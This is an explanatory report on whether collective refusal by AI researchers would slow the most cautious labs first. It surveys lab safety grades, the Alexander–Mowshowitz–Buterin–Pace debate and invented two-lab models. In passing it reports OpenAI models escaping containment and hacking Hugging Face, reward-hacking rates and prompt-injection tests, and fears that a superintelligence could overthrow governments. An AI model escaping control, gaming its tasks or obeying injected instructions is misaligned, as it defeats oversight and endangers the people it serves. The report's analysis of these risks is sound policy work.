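# Would collective refusal by AI researchers slow the most safety-conscious labs first?

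## The labs, their worried staff and what collective refusal means

Collective refusal means that many AI researchers agree to stop making AI systems more capable until their employers develop the technology more carefully. They could resign, strike or do only safety work. Some people who share the researchers' worries object that the staff most willing to refuse mostly work at the most careful companies, so a refusal would slow those companies first and help their careless rivals. They also argue that it would leave less worried people in charge of the work wherever it continued.

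The question became pressing in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and in September the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly quit Anthropic. A New York Times report in The Irish Times describes staff at four companies organising and pressing executives for a pause. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that more than 1,000 employees had backed a petition for "pacing the frontier" by October. By November the blogger Scott Alexander was arguing against what he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the view that worried staff should quit regardless of what rival labs do.

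### The labs, and why some of them pass for cautious

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. In December 2026 the leading three are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three have released new models in the past few weeks: OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The gaps between them are small. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195*, a weekly newsletter, that Astra matches Fable on one general index of capability and is three points behind on another. The comparison excludes the stronger models that labs keep in-house, but it suggests that a leading lab would not have to lose much ground to stop leading. These three are ahead of Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, and Mistral in France.

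This report calls a frontier lab cautious if many observers regard it as more safety-conscious than its rivals. That reputation comes partly from how the companies began. The critic Samin recalls in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that OpenAI's nonprofit structure once drew a lot of talent. Dario Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 with a few colleagues and co-founded Anthropic the next year, according to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*. Many of Anthropic's early and senior staff had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the movement's forum, lists several of them. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can in theory exercise significant control over the company. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence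 Inc. in June 2024. Its website gives safe superintelligence as its one goal and one product, Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*

Labs also earn the label "safety-conscious" by publishing safety frameworks, in which they name the dangerous capabilities they will test for and the safeguards they will add if a model has them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published one, but Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have not.

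The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, provides an outside view of the labs in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven reviewers, most of them academics, graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The Summer 2026 edition came out in July and was still the one listed on the institute's home page in early December. Scores use the American scale, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F. The existential safety domain covers the control of AI systems powerful enough to threaten humanity.

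| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade in Winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | F |
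| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded | F | F |

Anthropic ranks first, 0.38 points ahead of OpenAI, but the widest gap between neighbours is the 0.69 points between Google DeepMind and Meta. So if these grades support the label at all, they support it better for the top three labs as a group than for Anthropic alone. They also support it only by comparison, since no company has more than a D+ for existential safety in the scorecard (the accompanying text gives the highest grade as C-, without explaining the difference). The Future of Life Institute notes that the reviewers used evidence up to 3 June, so the grades predate the Hugging Face attack.

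The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if they neared certain danger thresholds. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), took this as a sign that the voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had built anything durable to replace it. Some of the companies now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. Their reasoning is close to the objection to collective refusal, which is that a careful company that stops alone lets a competitor take the lead.

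The labs rank differently when their models are tested instead of the companies themselves. In December the startup Gray Swan launched a tracker that tests models, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of the results. On reward hacking, where a model exploits loopholes to score well without doing the task, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate at 0.8 per cent. The rate was 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's two newest models, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. On prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best. A well-behaved model is weak evidence of how its maker would act under pressure, but the results make it harder to rank the labs' caution on a single scale.

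Some critics would not call any lab safety-conscious. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes a post in which Coxon wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "Neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorsed Coxon's warning. He said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning an AI much more capable than people, that is, for keeping its actions consistent with human goals.

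In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all been involved in serious scandals. Anthropic had privately circulated a draft federal bill that would let the government halt a training run only if the Commerce Secretary took a detailed case to one particular court, and any such order would lapse after 45 days. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October, and Wiblin thinks its reasons were probably a pretext. According to the Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI says that the three broke its rules on sensitive information and that their safety concerns had nothing to do with the firings. The researchers dispute this. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects to the very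 category of safety-conscious labs. He argues that any plan in which "the good guys" race ahead to gain time to be careful amounts to the same thing as an openly domineering race.

### The objection in five premises

The proposals depend on a distinction between capability work and safety work. Capability work makes models able to do more, by designing new architectures, running larger training runs and building the software behind them. Safety work tries to keep models under control, by testing them for dangerous behaviour, monitoring what they do and studying alignment.

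Capability work and safety work overlap. The reasoning models that OpenAI introduced in late 2024 did better at mathematics and coding because they wrote out their working before answering. This capability advance also gave safety researchers a written record to inspect. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired had been warning colleagues about newer designs that might speed up progress while making the systems harder to understand. Choosing an architecture is capability work by any ordinary definition, but a good deal of safety depends on who takes part in the decision.

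With that in hand, the objection comes down to five premises.

1. Safety-minded people cluster at the cautious labs.
2. The more worried a researcher is, the readier that researcher is to refuse.
3. A lab slows down when these people stop working.
4. Rival labs do not slow down with it.
5. How safely AI gets built depends on which labs are ahead, and on the attitudes of the people who work in them.

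The dispute over which labs deserve the label "cautious" matters much more to Premise 5 than to Premise 1. Premise 1 requires only that a lab have a reputation for caution. Samin thinks that Anthropic now attracts people with talk of safety much as OpenAI once did with its nonprofit structure. If he is right, the worried staff are at Anthropic whether or not the talk is honest. Premise 5 depends on the caution being real. Someone who thinks a lab's caution is mostly marketing can accept the first four premises and still not mind if the lab falls behind, because very little safety would be lost.

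How much a lab slows (premise 3) depends on how hard its people are to replace. Curi reports that the best researchers are in extremely short supply and that a few have pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, Alexander calls good researchers nearly irreplaceable, but he adds that AI systems able to improve themselves could start to make them obsolete as soon as next year. Premise 3 may therefore stop holding fairly soon, and researchers may lose the leverage that makes refusal attractive.

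Premise 4 is partly a forecast of other people's decisions. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out an American pause, arguing that "the Chinese won't pause". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff in September that the company was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. That commitment is to a joint slowdown, so it doesn't show what OpenAI would do if only Anthropic's researchers walked out.

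Curi gives an example of staff opinion apparently influencing a company, which bears on the part of premise 5 about attitudes. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. Employees also claim some credit for OpenAI's turn towards working with state lawmakers. Curi's sources say executives were also responding to a political backlash, so it is hard to say how much of the change the researchers caused.

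Two separate conclusions follow from the five premises. The first is the relative-speed effect, the change in one lab's position against its rivals because more of its staff refuse. It depends on premises 1 to 4 and the claim in premise 5 that it matters who is ahead. The second is the composition effect, the fall in the share of safety-minded people among those still working, at one lab or across the industry. It depends on fewer premises. If worried researchers are more willing to refuse (premise 2), those who remain will be less worried on average, even if all labs have the same mix of staff and slow equally. Premise 5 then explains why this matters.

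Collective refusal can have a composition effect without a relative-speed effect, or the reverse. In an invented example, two labs each have 100 researchers, 30 of them worried. If ten worried researchers resign from each lab, neither lab gains on the other, but the worried share at both falls from 30 per cent to 22 per cent (20 out of 90). If instead ten researchers walk out of only one lab, because it happens to be better organised, and three of the ten are worried, that lab loses ground to the other but its worried share stays at 30 per cent (27 out of 90). An argument or finding that rules out one effect therefore may not rule out the other.

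### Three ways to refuse

How far either effect goes depends a good deal on what the researchers actually do.

Resigning is the most final option. The lab permanently loses the person's work and their voice in internal arguments, though someone who leaves as publicly as Coxon did gains a voice outside. Much then depends on whether the lab can replace them. Staff who quit over safety "will simply be replaced" unless something changes, according to a September commentary that NDTV carried, while Alexander, as noted above, thinks replacing people in the top ranks is close to impossible. If the lab cannot fill the post, the relative-speed effect is largest. If it can, the lab hardly slows, but the composition effect remains and may well be worse, since the newcomer probably took the job knowing why it was free.

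Strikers, unlike staff who quit, intend to come back. The lab loses time during the strike, but its old mix of staff returns afterward unless the company has filled the jobs in the meantime, which Alexander notes is a real option for employers. Until then, the people who stayed make any decisions that can't wait. Sofia Liguori, an engineer at Google DeepMind who objected to the company's military contracts, tried something like a one-person strike. According to HR News' *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, she used up sick leave and holiday to stop working in April, the day after Google announced a classified contract with the Pentagon, and then resigned in October. She has since said that the staff should have gone on strike. Her concern was how people use AI now, which she distinguished from the fear of losing control of future systems, but she faced the same choice between quitting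 and stopping work as researchers who have that fear.

Researchers can also stay and do only safety work. Alexander's definition of SURA, as quoted in Zvi's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, excludes this option because it has worried employees quit "regardless of whether they're in capabilities or alignment roles". The objection is weakest against this form of refusal. Nobody leaves, so the share of worried people in the company does not change. The lab's capability work still slows, but the lab gets extra safety research in return, which is supposedly what a cautious lab would have used its advantage for anyway. Some of the composition effect remains within the company, because the capability teams, which choose the architectures, lose their most worried members. The arrangement also needs an employer willing to pay people who have declined part of their job, and an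 unwilling company can turn it into the first form by dismissing them.

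## The argument and the objections to it, as their authors put them

People who worry about AI have argued for years, mostly on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, about what happens when worried staff quit AI labs. In its early, short versions, the argument was that a lab that loses its worried staff will care less about safety, though it may also move more slowly. Some writers called this "evaporative cooling", because a liquid cools when its fastest molecules escape, which lowers the average speed of the remaining molecules even though none of them has slowed down.

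The point about rivals came up separately after Jan Leike, who helped run OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, resigned in 2024. One forum user suggested that quitting in protest might at least get the company's leaders thinking. The same user then countered that if OpenAI was unsafe, it might be worth trying to make sure that a safer lab, such as Anthropic, won the race. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to leave OpenAI for Anthropic, and to stay at Anthropic if they already work there.

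A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* applied similar reasoning to whole companies and countries. The commenter argued that if one of them announced a halt alone, nobody else could rely on it, the race would probably go on, and the halt would favour "the least responsible actors".

Other forum users questioned how many researchers were worried. One noted that calls for individual withdrawal seem to assume that most AI researchers worry about the risk. If only a few do, their departure leaves a lab almost as fast as before, with hardly anyone inside to object. This user thought that even capability work was a good choice for worried people, but was not very confident of this and wanted them to try several approaches. By contrast, some campaigners for a pause argued that even a pause by one country would make the world safer than no pause, because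 it would slow development worldwide.

Scott Alexander already supported a pause when he entered this debate. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on Astral Codex Ten, a supporter keeps describing a pause that covers both China and the United States, and his opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead. The supporter admits that China might refuse to agree, or might agree and then cheat, and is exasperated that they never discuss those possibilities. Alexander still distinguishes a mutual pause from a unilateral one, and he aims his recent argument only at people who want a unilateral pause.

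### Plan A, Plan C and what a lead is for

Alexander published "Against SURA" around the beginning of November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who disagrees with much of it, quotes its definition of SURA, which applies to companies, employees and countries that are "alignment-pilled", meaning that they take the problem of aligning advanced AI seriously. Under SURA, these companies must stop whether or not others would race on without them. Employees should quit even if they think their company is morally better than its competitors, and countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if they expect a country such as China to continue.

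SURA is therefore more demanding than collective refusal, because it requires researchers to stop regardless of what anyone else does, while a conditional pledge requires them to stop only if enough people at other labs promise the same. Alexander, who has himself proposed a union for AI company employees, does not object to joint action as such. His argument applies directly to a walkout at one cautious lab and less directly to a refusal at several.

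It is also unclear how many people hold the view he attacks. Alexander sees a consensus in favour of SURA among effective altruists and the overlapping community of rationalists around LessWrong. Mowshowitz denies this, and thinks that even a weak version of SURA, with some kind of fallback, is a minority position.

Alexander sorts the options into two plans. Plan A covers all the ways of working towards a global pause in AI development. He prefers it but expects it to fail. Plan C is his fallback, in which the companies that take alignment seriously stay ahead of the rest, pause together when AI is about to become really dangerous, and put their whole effort into aligning one system. In Buterin's summary, they then release that system at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

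Plan A, a global pause, depends on a worried public, informed politicians and technology for checking that nobody cheats, while Plan C depends on leading companies whose people care about alignment. Alexander wants to support Plan A while preparing for Plan C, which he thinks accounts for a large share of the futures that go well. He objects that SURA takes the people who care about alignment out of the companies where Plan C would need them. He also thinks SURA would make a global pause less likely, which Mowshowitz disputes.

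In Plan C, a lead matters because it gives a lab time to pause. A lab that is six months ahead of its nearest rival can stop capability work for almost six months without falling behind. In that time it can study a model more powerful than any its rivals have, and perhaps get the model to do much of the alignment research. If staff at the leading lab refuse to work now, they use up part of the lead early, and the lab can pause for fewer months when its models become dangerous.

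People who reason this way want to save the months of pausing for later, when they expect them to be worth more. The systems will be more dangerous by then, and researchers will be able to study ones closer to the powerful AI they are worried about. A company or country that stops voluntarily today may also find it harder to stop again. Another worry, raised under *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, is that progress may partly catch up with its old trend after a temporary slowdown. Powerful AI would then arrive later than it otherwise would, but the last stage of development before it would be shorter.

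Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it rewrote in February 2026, includes a condition of this kind, which ties pausing to having a significant lead over competitors. If a walkout erased Anthropic's lead, the company would also have less reason to pause under this policy. But the condition may seldom be met anyway, because little separates Anthropic's Fable from OpenAI's Astra. Plan C avoids some of this difficulty by having the cautious labs pause together, since the lead that counts is then the group's lead over everyone else.

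### Whether a few departures would hurt Plan C

Mowshowitz agrees with much of this. He says Alexander's strongest point is that a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen, so much of the hope rests on Plan C. He also agrees that SURA would damage Plan C if everyone followed it. But he disagrees with Alexander about departures on a reasonable scale. He thinks it is unclear whether these would help or hurt Plan C, and on balance expects them to help.

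His reason is that the two kinds of preparation overlap. Raising public alarm mainly helps with Plan A and persuading companies mainly helps with Plan C, but he thinks each helps somewhat with both. A researcher who resigns publicly may unsettle former colleagues and managers as well as voters. The resignation also sends a public signal, a benefit separate from any effect on the lab's speed.

This is a better defence of individual resignations than of collective refusal. The first well-known researcher to resign over safety gets a lot of attention, and the lab loses only one person. By the fiftieth resignation, the press has probably lost interest, and the lab has lost fifty people, some of whom it cannot replace. Organisers of a collective refusal want many researchers to take part, and Mowshowitz himself agrees that losing that many would hurt Plan C. They need to argue instead that a large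 refusal can slow several labs at once.

There is a similar dispute about the composition effect. Labs that lost their worried staff would be run by people who worry less, and some critics of the labs might welcome that. If visibly careless people ran AI development, governments might trust the companies less and regulate them sooner. On this view, worried staff give the labs undeserved respectability.

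But a lab could probably lose its most worried staff without looking any more careless to outsiders. Much of the ordinary work on a trained model is getting it to do what people want, for example by stopping it from flattering users or exploiting loopholes in its tasks. Most people who do this work do not think much about extreme risks and would not quit over them. A company could tell a politician that this work is alignment research, and the politician might not see the difference.

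Staying also has a drawback if the people who stay change their minds. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, which divides the options much as Alexander does, describes people who want status and have talked themselves into believing that they must build superintelligence first because they would do it most safely. Others joined the same effort because they sincerely wanted to help. The two groups often share communities, where the sincere people pick up the others' beliefs and become reluctant to support the alternative plan. The post acknowledges that this division is too neat and that most people fall somewhere on a spectrum. Still, it describes how a lab's worried staff could stop worrying without anyone leaving. Premise 5 depends on what people inside the lab are willing to object to, and counting the staff who once held safety-minded views would not show that.

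### Whether rivals would slow down as well

Premise 4, that rival labs do not slow down, is easiest to doubt when the rivals are copying the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) argues that the United States would lose less of its lead in a slowdown than many people think. It describes Chinese labs as "drafting", like cyclists who save effort by riding close behind the leader, where there is less wind. These labs train on the outputs of American models (distillation), use efficiency gains that American labs have already proved, buy similar training material more cheaply, read published research, and in some cases benefit from spying.

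ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow so closely, a difference of about seven months. If American labs held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have to wait roughly that much longer to learn from them, so the gap might hardly change or might even widen.

Restricting the inputs to AI development is less favourable to the United States. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power, or on the use of AI to automate AI research, to shrink the American lead. Some of the lead would probably survive, because China is short of chips and because each further step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so losing a large share of that power sets development back less than one might expect. A strike or mass resignation is much more like these restrictions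 than like a delayed release, because it takes away something labs need to make progress.

These figures concern countries and do not apply directly to a single company. If only Anthropic slowed down, a Chinese lab could keep following OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI does not depend on following Anthropic the way a lab six months behind depends on following the leaders. The finding therefore does little to support the case for a walkout at one cautious lab. It does help the case for refusal at all the leading American labs together, because the labs behind them would then have no leader to follow.

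The opposing view is that any slowdown in the United States shrinks its lead over China and leaves less time for a pause when one would matter most. ChinaTalk agrees that a slowdown shrinks the lead if it cuts into development. The two sides disagree about how many months would be lost, and therefore about whether the United States could risk acting without an agreement with China.

### Whether a lead could buy enough safety

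Even if the cautious labs keep their lead, Plan C fails unless a few months are enough to align a superintelligent system. In an exchange with Alexander that Mowshowitz reproduces, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he found it "extremely wild" to expect this from a lead of 6 to 12 months. He also objected to people betting everything on machines that they and their friends would build alone.

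Alexander said that a really good version of Plan C would have a 90 per cent chance of working or better. He explained that he puts the overall chance of AI catastrophe at 25 per cent, and that he took a little less than half of that because a really good Plan C would be much better than the situation he expects. That leaves a chance of success near 90 per cent, but he did not base it on an estimate of what alignment researchers could do in six or twelve months. If Habryka is right that 25 per cent is far too low, halving it does not address his objection.

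ChinaTalk estimates that the American lead over China is at the bottom of the range Habryka doubted. The lead available for Plan C could be even smaller, because some of the companies outside the cautious group are American.

Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander on roughly what success would look like. Researchers would combine a series of partial fixes that hold until AI systems can take over the alignment research, and the result might then improve itself. He can also see several ways to reach a chance of doom above 90 per cent. The fixes might not work even if researchers applied them well. The labs might apply them badly, which he considers very likely given the quality of their current work. Or people might solve alignment but use the resulting AI in a way that still ends in disaster.

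Followers of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about superintelligence, are more pessimistic still. They think alignment requires hitting a very small target on the first attempt, and that researchers who hand the work to AI systems will miss something essential. Mowshowitz respects this position but is not fully convinced.

Premise 5 depends heavily on how hard alignment is. If alignment is close to impossible on this timescale, it hardly matters which lab is first, because the cautious lab would fail too. If it is easy, a careless lab would probably succeed as well. A lead is most useful when a lab in a hurry would fail at alignment but could succeed with a few more months. Alexander's argument against unilateral stopping depends on a fair chance that alignment is in this middle range of difficulty. A researcher who thinks it is almost certainly outside that range has much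 less reason to protect Anthropic's lead.

The lab would also have to keep its lead while it paused. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks there is a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He also worries about a late pause, because if a lab built a very powerful system and then delayed its release for safety reasons, there is a good chance that the system or the techniques for building it would leak or be stolen. A theft could end the lead overnight and give a careless rival the system that the cautious lab had judged too dangerous to release.

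Christiano also doubts that the labs' methods of assessing risk are mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong. Under Plan C, the labs race until they reach the critical point and then stop, so they have to recognise that point in time. A company that recognised it late would have used its lead to build more capability. A company might also recognise it and keep going anyway, and the reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* had already found several labs weakening their promises to pause.

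Christiano wants to pause frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment are good enough to continue. His position supports stopping earlier than Plan C would, but it doesn't imply that the most careful lab should stop alone. His point about theft applies to whichever lab builds the dangerous system, and a careless lab might guard it no better.

### Buterin's objection that everyone can use the same argument

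Vitalik Buterin compares Plan C to an openly domineering plan from a post by Suhail, an American technology entrepreneur. Buterin finds Alexander's version wiser and more troubled than Suhail's, but he objects that anyone who feels sure of being on the right side could use the reasoning behind both.

Buterin makes the case from Alexander's own earlier essays. In the 2010s Alexander argued for "asymmetric weapons", methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Logical debate is one, at least in good conditions, while violence is symmetric because a bad person can punch as hard as a good one. Buterin adds a test in the spirit of the Golden Rule, which is to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted the same way. He thinks Plan C fails this test because a Chinese lab or a careless American one can believe just as sincerely that it should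 win, and if they all act on that belief, they all go faster.

The history of the industry gives him some support. In *The Singularity Paradox*, a newsletter essay prompted by Jacob Coxon's resignation, Alberto describes the leading labs as a chain, with OpenAI founded to stop DeepMind from winning and Anthropic founded to stop OpenAI. This account leaves a lot out, but if it is even partly right, people who decided that a safer lab had to win have repeatedly added another competitor to the race.

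Like drafting, this bears on premise 4, but in a different way. The premise treats the speed of rival labs as fixed. If they hurry partly because they fear Anthropic, they would have less reason to hurry if Anthropic slowed down. But the history above does not show that they would slow down too. A company that speeds up when it feels threatened may not slow down when a competitor drops out, especially if it is also racing for customers.

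*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply at length. Alexander agrees about bargaining. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments. His second is a pause that the most alignment-minded companies arrange among themselves, though he accepts that they might fail to arrange it. He rejects the idea that everyone should press the better side to surrender once bargaining has failed. Part of the dispute is therefore over what Plan C consists of. Buterin begins his summary with the cautious companies racing to widen their lead, while Alexander puts the attempt at a bargain first. The plan includes both, and a company could easily race without ever trying to bargain.

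### The argument by analogy

Alexander supported this reply with four analogies, which he says are imperfect, and Ben Pace answered on LessWrong on 3 December with four of his own. None of them is evidence about AI labs. They are useful because each fits the AI race only under certain conditions, and the two men disagree about those conditions.

| Analogy | Offered by | It fits the AI race only if |
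|---|---|---|
| People who dislike both US parties still support the Democrats as the lesser evil | Alexander | one side is bound to win, and a win for the better side would be tolerable |
| Nobody should ask Ukraine to surrender or good people to desert its army | Alexander | the cautious lab is defending others, and its own work does not endanger them |
| No country should give up all its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs | Alexander | the owner controls the weapon and can keep it without using it |
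| Honest people should stay on Twitter so that bad people do not dominate it | Alexander | they improve the place more than they strengthen it |
| Drug cartels plan to overthrow Mexico's government, and a citizens' militia plans to do it first | Pace | an authority exists that can stop both groups |
| Two countries race to build enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction | Pace | the weapon would kill its owners too, and a third country can stop them both |
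| A deadly social network gets an equally deadly competitor, whose makers promise to fix it later | Pace | the cautious lab's product is as dangerous as the careless lab's |
| A safety company starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding | Pace | better staff make little difference to what the device does |

The Twitter example is the closest to the composition effect, in which good people leave, bad people stay, and the place gets worse. But an honest person who stays on Twitter contributes a few posts, while a capable engineer who stays at a lab also makes its models more powerful. The comparison fits a safety researcher better than someone who designs new architectures.

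In Alexander's war and disarmament examples, winning or staying armed protects a country, but winning the AI race may not offer the same protection. If Ukraine wins, Ukrainians are safe from the invader, and a country's nuclear weapons do not escape and attack it. People who fear superintelligence fear that the winning lab will lose control of what it has built. If that risk is large even at the best lab, a win for the better side would protect people much less than a Ukrainian victory would.

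In Pace's examples of Mexico and the nuclear race, the reader has already disrupted the more dangerous group and must decide whether to reward or punish the other. The examples therefore leave out the problem Alexander was trying to solve, which is that a rival could race ahead. Both are good arguments for governments to treat all the labs alike if they ever get the power to stop them. They are much less help to an engineer at Anthropic who expects OpenAI to continue whatever she does.

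The doomsday device analogy is the closest to that engineer's situation. Pace describes a company that has switched from safety work to building the device, on the grounds that its people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety. He asks whether an employee should stay, or quit and condemn both the company and its competitor. The word "doomsday" makes it hard to answer that she should stay. Alexander would presumably reject the description, since he thinks a really good Plan C would probably work. The analogies mostly restate the disagreement about how dangerous the best lab would be.

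### The objection that accepts all five premises

A person can also agree with every premise and still think the engineer should quit, on the grounds that it is wrong to help build something that might kill everyone, regardless of what other companies do. Philosophers call this view deontological because it judges an act by duties and rules, not only by its results. Some campaigners for a pause explicitly say that each company has a moral duty not to advance dangerous capabilities, whatever the others do, though they too would prefer everyone to stop together.

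Mowshowitz comes close to this without quite adopting it. He says he is not a deontologist but that racing to superintelligence does seem "rather deontologically evil". He also allows that costs and benefits can sometimes justify a slightly evil act, provided the person doing it doesn't pretend it is anything else. Because of the moral objection, he thinks a researcher needs a very good reason to stay, and he fully rejects "someone else would do it anyway" as one.

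Alexander tried to weaken the objection by comparing working at a lab to paying to use its models, since customers support the labs too. Mowshowitz was appalled by the comparison. He argued that a customer adds a tiny amount to a company's revenue, while an employee's job is to develop the dangerous thing itself, so if both are wrong, the employee's work is far worse.

Many of the staff who stay do not think they are taking part in something wrong. Alberto describes people at AI companies who would rather be doing anything else but go to work because they believe that, without their work, AI will kill everyone. Such a person could accept that building dangerous AI is normally wrong and still think it worse to leave it to others. Alberto says that Coxon was one of these people until he lost that belief, and that others are close to losing it too.

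The moral objection applies more strongly to some jobs than to others. An engineer who makes models more capable is directly helping to build them, while a researcher who tests them for dangerous behaviour may be helping only indirectly, if at all. Someone could therefore hold the moral objection and ask only capability researchers to refuse, although SURA asks both groups to quit.

Someone who organises a collective refusal in order to make AI safer needs to show that it would do so, because if Alexander is right about the effects, the refusal would defeat its own purpose. A researcher who refuses on grounds of conscience does not need to show that refusal makes the world safer, so evidence about leads and staff counts should trouble only the organiser, even if both sign the same pledge.

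### Where the argument turns into a question of price

On several of Alexander's points, Mowshowitz replies that both sides should be "talking price". He thinks racing obviously uses up valuable time and people who quit obviously help to raise awareness. The open question is how much time, how much awareness, and what a lab would lose in return. Most of the exchange contains no figures. Alexander's 25 per cent and 90 per cent are exceptions, but they concern the chance of catastrophe, which is harder to check than figures about staff.

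In an earlier argument over a simple model of whether to race, a forum critic asked for a more useful kind of number. Suppose that AI has a 30 per cent chance of solving its own alignment problem, and that a unilateral pause would make a global pause only three percentage points more likely. Someone who believed both figures might well prefer to keep working, but might stop if the first figure were lower and the second higher. The logic of the two positions does not determine either figure.

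Other parts of the dispute are more factual. It should be possible to find out roughly how many worried researchers each lab employs, whether labs that lost such people became less careful, and whether competitors have ever slowed down when one of them paused. Alexander and his critics mostly rely on their expectations about these questions. A walkout that delayed Anthropic by two weeks would matter little to Plan C, but one that delayed it by five months could use up nearly all of the lead that ChinaTalk estimates the United States has over China.

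## What simple models show about speed, lead and staff composition

How much a walkout slows a lab depends on how many people leave, how much work each of them did and whether anyone takes over their jobs. A numerical example with two labs can illustrate this. All its inputs are invented, so it shows how the relative-speed and composition effects arise and what they are sensitive to, but not how large either would be at a real company.

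### Two invented labs

Labs A and B each have 1,000 researchers doing capability work. A is the cautious lab, where 400 researchers are worried about the dangers of AI, compared with 100 at B. Half of the worried researchers at each lab refuse to work, so A loses 200 people and B loses 50. Both labs keep their computing power. A starts with a three-month lead.

In this example, a lab's speed is proportional to the square root of its number of researchers. Doubling the researchers makes a lab only about 1.4 times as fast, because people duplicate each other's work and wait for the same chips. Economists use similar formulas. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) models AI research with a Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies computing resources raised to one power by the number of researchers raised to another. If computing resources are fixed, only the number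 of researchers can change the result. The example uses an exponent of one half for researchers, which is invented like its other figures.

A keeps 80 per cent of its staff, and the square root of 0.80 is 0.894, so it runs at 89.4 per cent of its old pace. B keeps 95 per cent and runs at 97.5 per cent. Over a year A makes 10.7 months of ordinary progress and B makes 11.7, so A's lead falls from 3 months to about 2.0. A goal that A would have reached in 12 months now takes it 13.4.

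The walkout cuts the lead of A, the cautious lab, by a third, but it also gives the world another 1.4 months before anybody reaches the goal, and A still gets there about two months before B. Opponents of the walkout could cite the first result and supporters the other two. At these speeds B would need just over three years to catch up. If A had started only one month ahead, B would catch up in about a year. The smaller lead may be more realistic, because the newest models from the real leading labs are close together.

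The share of staff who are worried falls from 40 per cent to 25 per cent at A (200 out of 800) and from 10 per cent to 5.3 per cent at B (50 out of 950). Across both labs it falls from 25 per cent to about 14 per cent. B, the careless lab, slows down very little, but its staff composition also changes because it loses the same proportion of its worried people as A.

Each of the other rows in this table changes one assumption.

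| What changes | A's lead after a year (months) | A's 12-month goal | Worried share at A | Worried share at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: half of the worried refuse | 2.0 | 1.4 months late | 25% | 5.3% |
| 50 people refuse at each lab | 3.0 | 0.3 months late | 36.8% | 5.3% |
| The labs replace everyone who refuses, and 10% of the new hires are worried | 3.0 | on time | 22% | 5.5% |
| The refusers strike for three months and all return | 2.8 | 0.3 months late | 40% | 10% |
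| B's 50 refusers join A, where nobody refuses | 3.6 | 0.3 months early | 42.9% | 5.3% |
| Each refuser did the work of two ordinary researchers | 1.4 | 2.7 months late | 25% | 5.3% |

If 50 people refuse at each lab, A keeps its whole lead, but the delay is less than a quarter as long. Worried researchers at B would also have to be much more willing to refuse than those at A, because 50 people are half of the worried group at B but only an eighth of it at A. Equal numbers preserve the lead only because the labs are the same size. If B had 2,000 researchers, losing 50 would slow it by about half as much, and A's lead would fall to 2.85 months. Anyone drafting a conditional pledge with the same trigger at each lab would therefore have to choose between equal numbers and equal proportions.

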